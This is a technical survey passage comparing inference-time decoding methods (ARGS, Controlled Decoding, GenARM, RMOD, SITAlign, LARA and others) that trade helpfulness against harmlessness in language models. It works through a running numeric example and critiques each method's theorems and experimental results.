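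A weight fixes an exchange rate between objectives. At equal weights in the running example, one unit of cost offsets two units of reward, whatever the prompt. How often harm occurs at that rate depends on how likely the reference model is to write each response. For example, a second prompt could have the same four scores but reference probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.30 for A, B, C and D. The equal mixture is unsafe 13% of the time on the first prompt and 83% of the time on the second, where the greedy choice is C.

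The exchange rate also depends on the units of the scores. If the cost model's numbers were half as large, with every ranking unchanged and the same multiplier of −4, the equal mixture on the first prompt would be unsafe 29% of the time. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models are only ever identified up to such rescalings. That is slightly too strong for scores fitted to pairwise comparisons, because a difference in score is then the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other, which fixes the scale. But those units reflect how consistently people agree, not how serious the harm is. The paper normalises the scores within each batch of candidate replies, which makes the weights independent of scale but also makes the effect of a given cost depend on the other candidates in the batch.

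An operator could instead set a limit on harm and look for weights that satisfy it, but such weights may not exist. Suppose the limit for the first prompt is 0.1% harmful replies. The share of harmful replies falls steadily as weight moves to the safety model, but even when that model has all the weight, the share is 0.46%, more than four times the limit.

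## What do reward-guided decoding and sampling establish?

Mixing tuned models one token at a time introduces an error because it doesn't account for how each partial reply is likely to continue. Reward-guided methods steer a single frozen reference model with a score. Most differ mainly in how they estimate what a partial reply will become.

### The exact next-token rule

For a partial reply $y_{\le t}$, let $W$ be the average exponentiated score of everything that the reference model might write from there:

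$$W(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\;\middle|\;y\text{ begins with }y_{\le t}\right].$$

Under the tilted distribution, the replies that begin with $y_{\le t}$ have a total probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)\,W(x,y_{\le t})/Z(x)$. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter gives the exact rule:

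$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{W(x,y_{\le t})}{W(x,y_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. A decoder with access to $W$ could sample exactly from the tilted distribution, one token at a time.

In the four-reply example, suppose the refusal A opens with "Sorry" and the other three replies open with "Sure". The score is −4 × cost and $\beta=1$. After "Sorry", $W$ is 1. After "Sure", the reference model writes the safe reply B 60% of the time and a harmful reply 40% of the time, so $W=0.6+0.4\times e^{-4}=0.607$. Both openings have a reference probability of 0.5, so the exact rule gives "Sorry" a probability of $1/1.607$, or 62%.

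No decoder can average over every possible completion of a real reply, and a small sample estimates that average well only if the completions' exponentiated scores are similar. Suppose one completion in 10,000 has an exponentiated score of a million and the rest have a score of 1. The true average is about 101, but a sample of 100 completions would miss the rare one 99% of the time and give an estimate of 1.

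### Scoring unfinished replies

The cheapest substitute for $W$ is an ordinary reward model applied to the unfinished text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, do this much as reward-augmented decoding does, and give each of the $k$ most probable next tokens $v$ the score

$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,r(x,[y_{<t},v]),$$

where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the language model's own score for the token and $w$ sets the strength of the steering. ARGS then takes the token with the highest total or samples from a softmax over the $k$ totals.

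This would match the exact rule if the reward model's score for a prefix were proportional to $\log W$, but its training doesn't ensure this. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on comparisons of complete replies may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training loss contains no partial replies, so it can't penalise bad scores for them. Training on partial replies is possible, but most datasets contain no comparisons of them, and people find them hard to compare.

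ARGS still improved on ordinary greedy decoding. Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% higher average reward with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and Anthropic's dialogue data. The same reward model steered the decoder and measured the gain, so the gain mainly shows that the search worked. GPT-4, a separate judge, preferred the ARGS reply or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising $w$ increased the average reward up to a point, then reduced it.

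In DeAL, Huang and colleagues look ahead before scoring, which makes the scored text more like the text the reward model was trained on. They used one reward model for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for both. The table gives the share of replies that evaluators judged harmless or helpful. HarmfulQ is a set of harmful questions, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Decoder | Harmless (HarmfulQ) | Harmless (HH-RLHF) | Helpful (HH-RLHF) |
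|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Steered for harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Steered for helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Steered for both | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A perfect result on HarmfulQ didn't carry over to the dialogue data, where a third of the replies were harmful even with the best decoder. All of these figures are multiples of 1/30 after rounding, which suggests that the test sets were tiny.

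### Learned value functions

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate model to predict how a partial reply will turn out. They define its value as the expected reward if the reference model finishes it:

$$V^{*}(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\mid y\text{ begins with }y_{\le t}\right].$$

At each step, the decoder samples the next token $y_t$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\exp(\lambda V(x,y_{\le t}))$, where $V$ is a learned estimate of $V^{*}$ and $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. The paper's Theorem 2.1 proves that, when $V=V^{*}$, this distribution uniquely maximises an objective that trades off the expected gain in value against the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at that one token.

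The abstract describes this as provably sampling from a solution to the reinforcement-learning objective. That is true of the token-by-token objective, but not of the sequence-level objective that gives the tilted distribution. The exact rule averages the exponentiated scores, while Controlled Decoding exponentiates the average score. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The two are close when the scaled scores vary little.

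They differ substantially when harm is rare or avoidable. In the example, the average score after "Sure" is −1.6, which gives "Sure" a weight of $e^{-1.6} \approx 0.20$, compared with 0.607 under the exact rule. Even a perfect value function would therefore make the decoder refuse 83% of the time instead of 62%. This is because $V^{*}$ is calculated as if the unsteered model will write the rest of the reply, whereas the exact rule accounts for later steering away from harmful endings.

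Controlled Decoding gives two ways to train $V$. The first samples replies from the reference model and fits the value of every prefix to the final reward by least squares. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, gradient descent on this loss reaches a stationary point of the ideal loss, the squared distance to $V^{*}$. A stationary point may fit poorly, so the theorem does not bound the error. The second, CD-Q, fits the value of each prefix to the average value one token later. Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification of CD-Q provably converges, but they use the unmodified version.

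On 1,500 test comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data, the reward model scored the reply that people preferred higher 71% of the time, and both learned value functions did so 63% of the time. These were complete replies, which should be easier to judge than partial ones.

The plain expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their expected values, so an operator can change the weights without retraining. $W$ lacks this property because it involves the exponential of the sum. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, so Mudgal and colleagues used the way expected values combine to add a length penalty. The penalty kept the length down but lowered the win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness.

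Token-by-token control did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness in the paper's experiments. The paper also warns of "inconsistent behavior of alignment techniques in improving safety".

### Token-level reward models

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build a reward model that scores each token directly. They write the reward of a reply as the log-probability that a second language model, $\pi_r$, gives to it:

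$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training uses ordinary comparisons of complete replies and raises the total for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The decoder then samples the next token from

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

so each token needs only one pass through each model.

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form without changing the tilted distribution. Subtracting $\log\sum_z\exp r(x,z)$ from a reward $r$ gives the logarithm of a probability distribution over replies. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the normalisation.

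The GenARM paper concludes from its theorem that GenARM can guide a frozen model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model can reach. The theorem supports this for the tilted distribution over complete replies, but the decoder normalises after every token, which gives a different distribution. In the exact rule, the factor for a token depends on which endings the reference model would go on to write, but $\pi_r$ contains no information about what the reference model tends to write.

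The next table applies the three rules to the example, still with a score of −4 × cost and $\beta=1$, assuming perfect learned models.

| Next-token rule | Refuses (reply A) | Gives a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 62% | 0.46% |
| Controlled Decoding | 83% | 0.20% |
| GenARM | 49% | 0.61% |

GenARM gives more harmful replies than the exact rule here, and Controlled Decoding gives fewer. Other rewards or sets of replies could reverse the order.

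Xu and colleagues tested GenARM, ARGS and Transfer-Q against DPO fine-tuning on 300 dialogue prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM won 48% of its comparisons and lost 45%, while ARGS won 24% and lost 71%. Transfer-Q, which writes 20 more tokens for each of ten candidates before scoring them, won 31%. It took 131 seconds to produce 128 tokens, whereas GenARM took 7.3 seconds and ARGS took 7.7. On longer answers, ARGS often produced gibberish, which fits the theorem about arbitrary scores for partial replies.

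For several objectives, GenARM trains one token-level reward model per objective and multiplies them all into the next-token distribution, each with its own exponent. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, object that reward models trained separately can conflict when combined, and that running all of them is slow. PARM replaces them with one reward model that takes the vector of weights $\alpha$ as an input. It does this through an adapter, a small trainable addition to each of the model's weight matrices:

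$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original matrix, $s$ is a constant, $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $W(\alpha)$ is a small $r\times r$ matrix that depends on the weights. (This $W$ has nothing to do with the average in the exact rule.)

PARM's theorem is about this adapter. If $B$ and $A$ both have rank $r$, multiplying each column of $B$ by each row of $A$ gives $r^2$ linearly independent matrices. The ordinary adapter $BA$ combines only $r$ of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that their adapter is more expressive, which is true when $B$ and $A$ stay fixed while $\alpha$ varies. For any single $\alpha$, though, the extra matrix $W(\alpha)$ adds no expressiveness, because an ordinary adapter could learn $W(\alpha)A$ in place of $A$. The theorem does not show how often the decoder's replies are harmful.

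PARM's benefit is practical. Lin and colleagues report that it needs less computation at inference and produces outputs that better match the requested weights. They also report that a 7-billion-parameter PARM could steer a frozen 65-billion-parameter model. *UniARM* (2026) continues this line of work with another unified reward model.

### Choosing among complete replies

Scoring only complete replies avoids the problem of scoring partial ones. Rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the tilted distribution. It draws a reply from the reference model and accepts it with probability $\exp((r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is at least the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. If high rewards are rare, this can take an extremely large number of draws. Practical versions replace $r_{\max}$ with a lower threshold, such as the value of 12 that *Gradient-Guided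 Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses for one reward model. Replies that score above the threshold then get less than their full weight.

Best-of-N has a fixed cost instead, and a standard formula limits how far it can move the output:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose that ties have negligible probability, and let $u$ be the share of the reference distribution that scores below a given reply. That reply is returned only if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Under the reference model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence is therefore

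$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Ties can only lower it. For $N=16$, the bound is $2.77-0.94=1.84$.

This bound limits drift from the reference model but does little to limit harm. In the four-reply example, best-of-16 on reward alone returns a harmful reply unless all 16 draws are safe, so its reply is harmful 97% of the time. Its KL divergence is about 1.47, well within the bound. If the score is −cost instead, best-of-16 returns a harmful reply only when all 16 draws are harmful, which has probability $0.2^{16}$, or less than one in a hundred billion.

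So best-of-N with a correct safety score is very effective on this prompt. If the reference model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, which depends on the prompt, the failure rate is $p^N$. On the second prompt from the discussion of weights, $p$ is 0.9 and the failure rate is 19%. A hostile user looks for prompts on which $p$ is close to 1, and the KL bound is the same 1.84 for all of these prompts.

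Even if the score is wrong, best-of-N can raise the probability of harm by at most a factor of $N$, because the returned reply is one of $N$ draws from the reference model. This weak guarantee is useful if the reference model is harmful once in a million replies, but not if it is harmful once in five. It does not cover what happens to best-of-N's benefits when the score is wrong.

Blockwise search applies the same idea to shorter pieces of text. In Mudgal and colleagues' version, the decoder draws $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest learned value and repeats. Users can start reading after the first block, and the search needs fewer candidates for the same reward. When the aim was to make replies longer, blockwise search with $K=6$ matched best-of-50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it clearly beat token-by-token control but did not match best-of-N.

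The drawback of blockwise search is a looser limit on drift, because the bound applies to each block. For a 256-token reply written in 16-token blocks with $K=16$, the bounds add up to about 29. Mudgal and colleagues present the method as an empirical success and acknowledge that it doesn't optimally solve the sequence-level objective.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, a general statistical method, works on several partial replies, called particles, at once. At each step, it adds a token to every particle and weights the particle based on an estimate of $W$ for the longer prefix. It then resamples, so particles with large weights multiply and those with small weights tend to disappear. At the end, the true score replaces the estimate. If the estimates come from a learned function of the prefix, the method is called twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

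The weights correct for errors in the estimates. Under standard conditions, a reply drawn from the final particles follows the tilted distribution more closely as the number of particles grows, even if the estimates are poor. Controlled Decoding and GenARM have no similar correction, so more computation does not bring them closer to that distribution.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many particles, but an operator might run only 16. With so few, a bad estimate can eliminate a prefix that would have led to a good reply, and every surviving particle may descend from the same early mistake. Even in the limit, sampling can produce harmful replies, because the tilted distribution can contain them.

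### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

All of these methods leave an operator with several objectives to choose the weights by hand. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, let the decoder choose them, against itself. The method, RMOD, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It starts from one value function $V_g$ for each of $G$ objectives, defined as in Controlled Decoding, and writes the reply in blocks. For each block, it sets up a game:

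$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{G}w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[V_g(z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is a distribution over the next block $z$, $V_g(z)$ is the expected final score on objective $g$ if the reference model generates everything after $z$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. One player picks $\pi$, and the other picks the weights that minimize the weighted average of the expected scores. That average is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest score, so the game amounts to raising the lowest expected score among the objectives.

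The objective is linear in $w$ and concave in $\pi$, so the minimax theorem allows the two players to move in either order. If the weights come first, the best reply to them is a tilted distribution,

$$\pi_w(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)\Big),$$

and its value is the logarithm of its normalising total. The whole game therefore reduces to

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\;\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)\Big)\Big].$$

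This is a convex problem with as many variables as objectives, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Son and colleagues prove that $w^{*}$ and $\pi_{w^{*}}$ form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At the equilibrium, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and every objective with zero weight has an expected value at least that high.

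Here, "robust" refers to the worst case over weightings of the rewards the operator supplied, not over replies or prompts. Robustness in this sense sets no minimum for any objective.

In the running example, suppose each complete reply is one block and $\lambda=1$. Let helpfulness be twice the reward, and let harmlessness be 4 for a safe reply and 0 for a harmful one.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lower of the two | RMOD equilibrium |
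|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 44% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

At equilibrium, helpfulness has a weight of 0.72 and both objectives have an expected value of 2.44, yet 39% of the replies are harmful. The game balances only the two averages, so safe replies can offset harmful ones. A decoder that maximized the lower of a reply's two scores would choose B.

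The result also depends on where each score's zero is set. If we subtract 4 from every harmlessness score, a safe reply gets 0 and a harmful one gets −4. A reward model trained on rankings could just as well have learned these scores. But harmlessness is now the lower objective whatever the decoder does, so it gets all the weight, and the harmful share drops from 39% to 0.46%. In an experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset, Son and colleagues normalise the rewards to prevent differences in scale from affecting the results, and this choice partly determines which objective counts as the worst.

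To run the method on a real model, they use the following algorithm.

1. Draw $K$ blocks of $B$ tokens from the reference model and estimate every $V_g$ for each block.
2. Start with equal weights and adjust them by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps.
3. Append the block with the highest weighted value to the reply, and repeat until the reply is complete.

The equilibrium theorem covers none of these steps. The value functions are learned, with no bound on their error. A sample of $K$ blocks replaces the expectation. The sampling already accounts for each block's reference probability, but the published formula weights by it again, which favours common blocks. The last step matters most, because the algorithm always takes the top block, while an equilibrium usually requires random choices. In the example, C and D have a weighted value of 2.87 and B has 2.57. Even with the exact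 weights, choosing the best of 16 replies this way would give a harmful reply 97% of the time, compared with 39% at the equilibrium.

The experiments are more encouraging than that example. Son and colleagues tested Google's small open model Gemma-2-2b-it with $K=16$ and $B=16$ on 1,024 of Anthropic's dialogue prompts. Worst-case reward is the lower of the two objectives' scores. For the win rate, GPT-4o scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and a method won a prompt if its lower score beat the reference model's lower score.

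| Method | Worst-case reward | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% |
| Same blockwise search, equal weights | 1.12 | 57.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's replies | 1.00 | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% |
| DPO, equal weights | 0.39 | 52.8% |

RMOD has the highest reward by a fair margin, but its lead with the independent judge is small. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so 59.1% is hard to distinguish from 57.6%. Best-of-16 on the helpfulness reward alone reached 58.5%. The extra optimisation adds little time, since RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for blockwise search with fixed weights. The fine-tuned copy took only 0.32 seconds and keeps most of the benefit without search.

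Weighting the five UltraFeedback objectives equally lowered safety while improving the other scores, whereas RMOD raised the worst score. With up to ten objectives from a dataset of human values, RMOD still outperformed equal weighting, but both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

Raising the worst objective doesn't always make a reply safer. When a prompt asked the model for the ugliest part of its body, weighting the objectives equally produced a reply that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's reply scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness. Helpfulness was the weaker objective, so RMOD lowered harmlessness somewhat to improve it.

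## Can a limit on harm replace a hand-set weight?

RMOD lowered harmlessness because it treats harmlessness as one more score to balance. An operator who knows how much harm is tolerable, but not how much reward a unit of harm is worth, can write the tolerable level into the problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

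The operator now chooses $\tau$, and the optimisation works out the weight. The limit is an expected-cost constraint, so single replies can exceed it.

### Safe RLHF's moving weight

This formulation entered language-model training with Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty and train on

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the price, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

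Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than Safe RLHF did. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint doesn't account for the whole drop, because the later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

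### The multiplier behind a limit

Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the best distribution is the reference model tilted by $r-\lambda c$. A limit on harm therefore leads to the same kind of decoder as a hand-set weight. The limit determines which weight to use, and the remaining problem is to find it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed how to do this before training anything. Their tool is the dual function, which for a single cost limit is

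$$g(\lambda)=\lambda\tau+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log Z_\lambda(x)\right],$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the normalising total of the tilted distribution with $r-\lambda c$ in place of the reward. The dual function gives the best value a decoder could reach if exceeding the limit cost $\lambda$ per unit instead of being forbidden, and staying below it earned a credit at the same rate. A decoder that respects the limit never loses from this change, so $g(\lambda)$ is never below the best constrained value. Strong duality means that the smallest $g(\lambda)$ equals that value. It holds here if some allowed distribution has an average cost strictly below $\tau$, which is known as the Slater condition.

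The derivative has a simple meaning:

$$g'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)],$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the tilted distribution for that multiplier. It is the limit minus the expected cost. The second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, which is never negative, so a higher multiplier never increases the expected cost. If the limit already holds at $\lambda=0$, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise a binary search finds the point where the expected cost equals the limit.

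For the four replies with $\beta=1$ and a limit of 0.05, a search between 0 and 4 starts as follows.

| Multiplier | Unsafe share | Limit minus expected cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2% | −0.082 | up |
| 3 | 5.3% | −0.003 | up |
| 3.5 | 3.3% | 0.017 | down |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 0.008 | down |
| 3.125 | 4.7% | 0.003 | down |

The weight settles at about 3.06. The decoder then gives A 36% of the time, B 59%, C 3.75% and D 1.25%. Average reward is 0.69, almost the same as the reference model's 0.70, and the unsafe share drops from 20% to 5%. That is a good trade and meets the limit exactly, but one reply in twenty is still unsafe.

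The multiplier is not an absolute price of harm. For the same limit it would be 2.17 at $\beta=0.5$ and 4.68 at $\beta=2$.

### SITAlign: a threshold at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies limits during decoding. Its method, SITAlign, follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people optimise their main goal and accept anything good enough on the others.

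The paper's evidence for thresholds comes from replies by Zephyr-7B-β, an open 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model scored the replies' harmlessness between −36 and 0. GPT-4 then judged replies from six equal score ranges and found more than 90% of those at −12 or above harmless, so raising scores much further seems to gain little. As described, each range held only 20 replies. If nearly one in ten replies that pass the threshold is harmful, the threshold doesn't separate safe replies from harmful ones.

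SITAlign solves a small constrained problem each time it picks a token. Let $Q_i(s,z)$ be the final score on objective $i$ that the decoder can expect if it adds token $z$ to the text so far, $s$. With thresholds $b_i$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_1(s,z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(s,z)]\ge b_i\;\;\text{for }i\ge 2.$$

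The objective is concave and the constraints are linear in $\pi$, so the duality argument applies again. The solution multiplies each token's probability by $\exp((Q_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_iQ_i)/\beta)$. SITAlign estimates the $Q_i$ with Transfer-Q. For each of ten candidate tokens, Transfer-Q completes the reply with an already tuned model and scores the result.

Because every partial reply gets its own multipliers, a harmless prompt can't offset a harmful one. The constraint still applies to an average over the ways the reply could continue.

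Running a search at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation around $\lambda=0$, which gives a formula for the multipliers. This approximation can be very inaccurate. In the running example, with each reply treated as one token and a limit of 5% unsafe replies, a quadratic approximation of $g$ gives a multiplier of 1.92 instead of 3.06, and 14% of replies are unsafe. The published formula is cruder because it replaces the logarithm of the normalising total with the total itself. It also expands around a point where the main reward's multiplier is zero, so it doesn't account for how strongly that reward favours C and D. Applied to the cost alone, it gives a multiplier of 0.75, and 35% of replies are unsafe.

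The paper's theorems concern the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus each multiplier times the margin by which its constraint holds:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_i]-b_i\right).$$

Theorem 5.1 assumes the correct multipliers $\lambda^*$ and bounds the algorithm's shortfall:

$$\mathcal L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)-\mathcal L(\pi_{\text{Alg}},\lambda^*)\;\le\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})-\beta h.$$

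Here $\rho^*$ and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ are the optimal and reference distributions over complete replies, $\alpha$ is the KL coefficient used to tune the baseline model, and $h$ is the sum of the algorithm's token-by-token divergence from that baseline. Theorem 5.2 shows that the loss from approximating the multipliers is at most $\Lambda(\beta L_{\log}L_Z+b_{\max})$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest possible size of the multipliers, $b_{\max}$ is the largest threshold, and $L_{\log}$ and $L_Z$ limit how fast the logarithm and the normalising total can change.

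Neither theorem bounds how far the decoder can exceed a threshold. In the running example, the decoder with a multiplier of 1.92 has an unsafe share almost three times the limit, yet it falls only 0.06 short of the optimum on the Lagrangian, because its higher reward and smaller divergence from the reference model make up for most of the extra harm. The bound in Theorem 5.2 doesn't shrink as the multipliers become more accurate, since the proof replaces their error with $\Lambda$. Another bound, on divergence from the reference model, has $T/\beta$ in the main text but $1/(\beta T)$ in the appendix's proof, where $T$ is the length of the reply. At 2,048 tokens, the paper's maximum, these differ by a factor of more than four million.

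In the experiments, SITAlign beat MOD by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred a method's reply to the baseline model's or called a tie. SITAlign also met its harmlessness threshold, which the paper set to correspond to a score of 50% on the same measure. That score means GPT-4 judged the replies at least as harmless as the baseline's half the time, so it doesn't show how many replies were harmful. With humour as the constrained objective, the helpfulness gain was about 10%.

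MOD scored higher on the constrained objectives, so the two methods made different trade-offs. A lower weight on harmlessness might have brought MOD closer to SITAlign, and by duality every exactly solved limit has an equivalent weight. A threshold's practical advantage is that it is easier to choose. Raising the threshold increased harmlessness slightly and then hardly at all, while helpfulness fell.

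### LARA: one multiplier for all prompts

Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), finds its multiplier once, before deployment. They took 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and generated 20 replies to each with the reference model. The helpfulness and harm scores for these replies are enough to estimate $g$ and run the binary search. Any decoder that accepts a score can then use $r-\hat\lambda c$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the estimated multiplier.

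Their finite-sample theorem bounds the error in $\hat\lambda$. With $n$ calibration prompts and $K$ replies to each,

$$\mathbb{P}\left(|\hat\lambda-\lambda^*|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)\ge1-\delta,\qquad\varepsilon=C\left[\frac{2q+q^2}{2\sqrt K}+\frac{\Lambda C}{n\beta}+\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{2n+2}{\delta}}\,\right],$$

where $q=\exp(2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta)$. The assumptions are as follows.

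- Rewards stay within $\pm R$ and costs within $\pm C$.
- The calibration prompts are independent draws from the distribution on which the limit is to hold.
- The correct multiplier $\lambda^*$ is unique and lies strictly inside the search interval $[0,\Lambda]$.
- The second derivative of $g$ is at least $\mu>0$ throughout that interval.
- $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$ times the distance from $\lambda^*$ to the nearer end of the interval.

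The last assumption is hard to meet because $q$ is exponential in the range of the scores. In the four-reply example, with $\Lambda=4$, $q$ is about 163,000, and the theorem doesn't apply until $K$ exceeds $5\times10^{23}$ replies per prompt. The search can work with far fewer, but the theorem can't be used to decide how many. It does establish that $\hat\lambda$ approaches $\lambda^*$ as both $n$ and $K$ grow.

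The bound is also on the error in the multiplier, not on the cost, and a multiplier slightly below $\lambda^*$ slightly exceeds the limit. Chittepu and colleagues therefore repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the calibration set and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers. They call this a robustness heuristic and don't analyse it.

They tested LARA with best-of-20 and Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, at a range of limits.

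| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

Every achievable limit held, usually by a margin of about 0.13. This is good evidence that the calibration works on similar prompts, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that any smaller multiplier would violate the limit. At a limit of −4.00, interpolating between the rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have been enough. At −3.50, best-of-20 met the limit without any penalty.

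The limits are harder to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues used a limit of −4 for Llama, whose average cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which needed a looser limit. They describe fitting the cost model only to comparisons, which leaves its zero point arbitrary, so neither number corresponds to a rate of harmful replies. Huang, Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring a fixed improvement over the reference model, since the size of an improvement doesn't depend on where zero is.

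Best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier of 0.6 had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, as scored by separately trained reward and cost models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and competitive with it on harmlessness, but Safe RLHF was better overall. With no penalty, best-of-20 gave highly harmful replies, and a multiplier of 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety.

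GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same replies barely differed between the three multipliers. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They may be partly right, but the judge's harmlessness ratings did improve with the multiplier for the token-level methods ARGS and CD-Q. So the evidence for a safety gain with best-of-20, the method that the theory is supposed to fit best, comes only from learned cost models.

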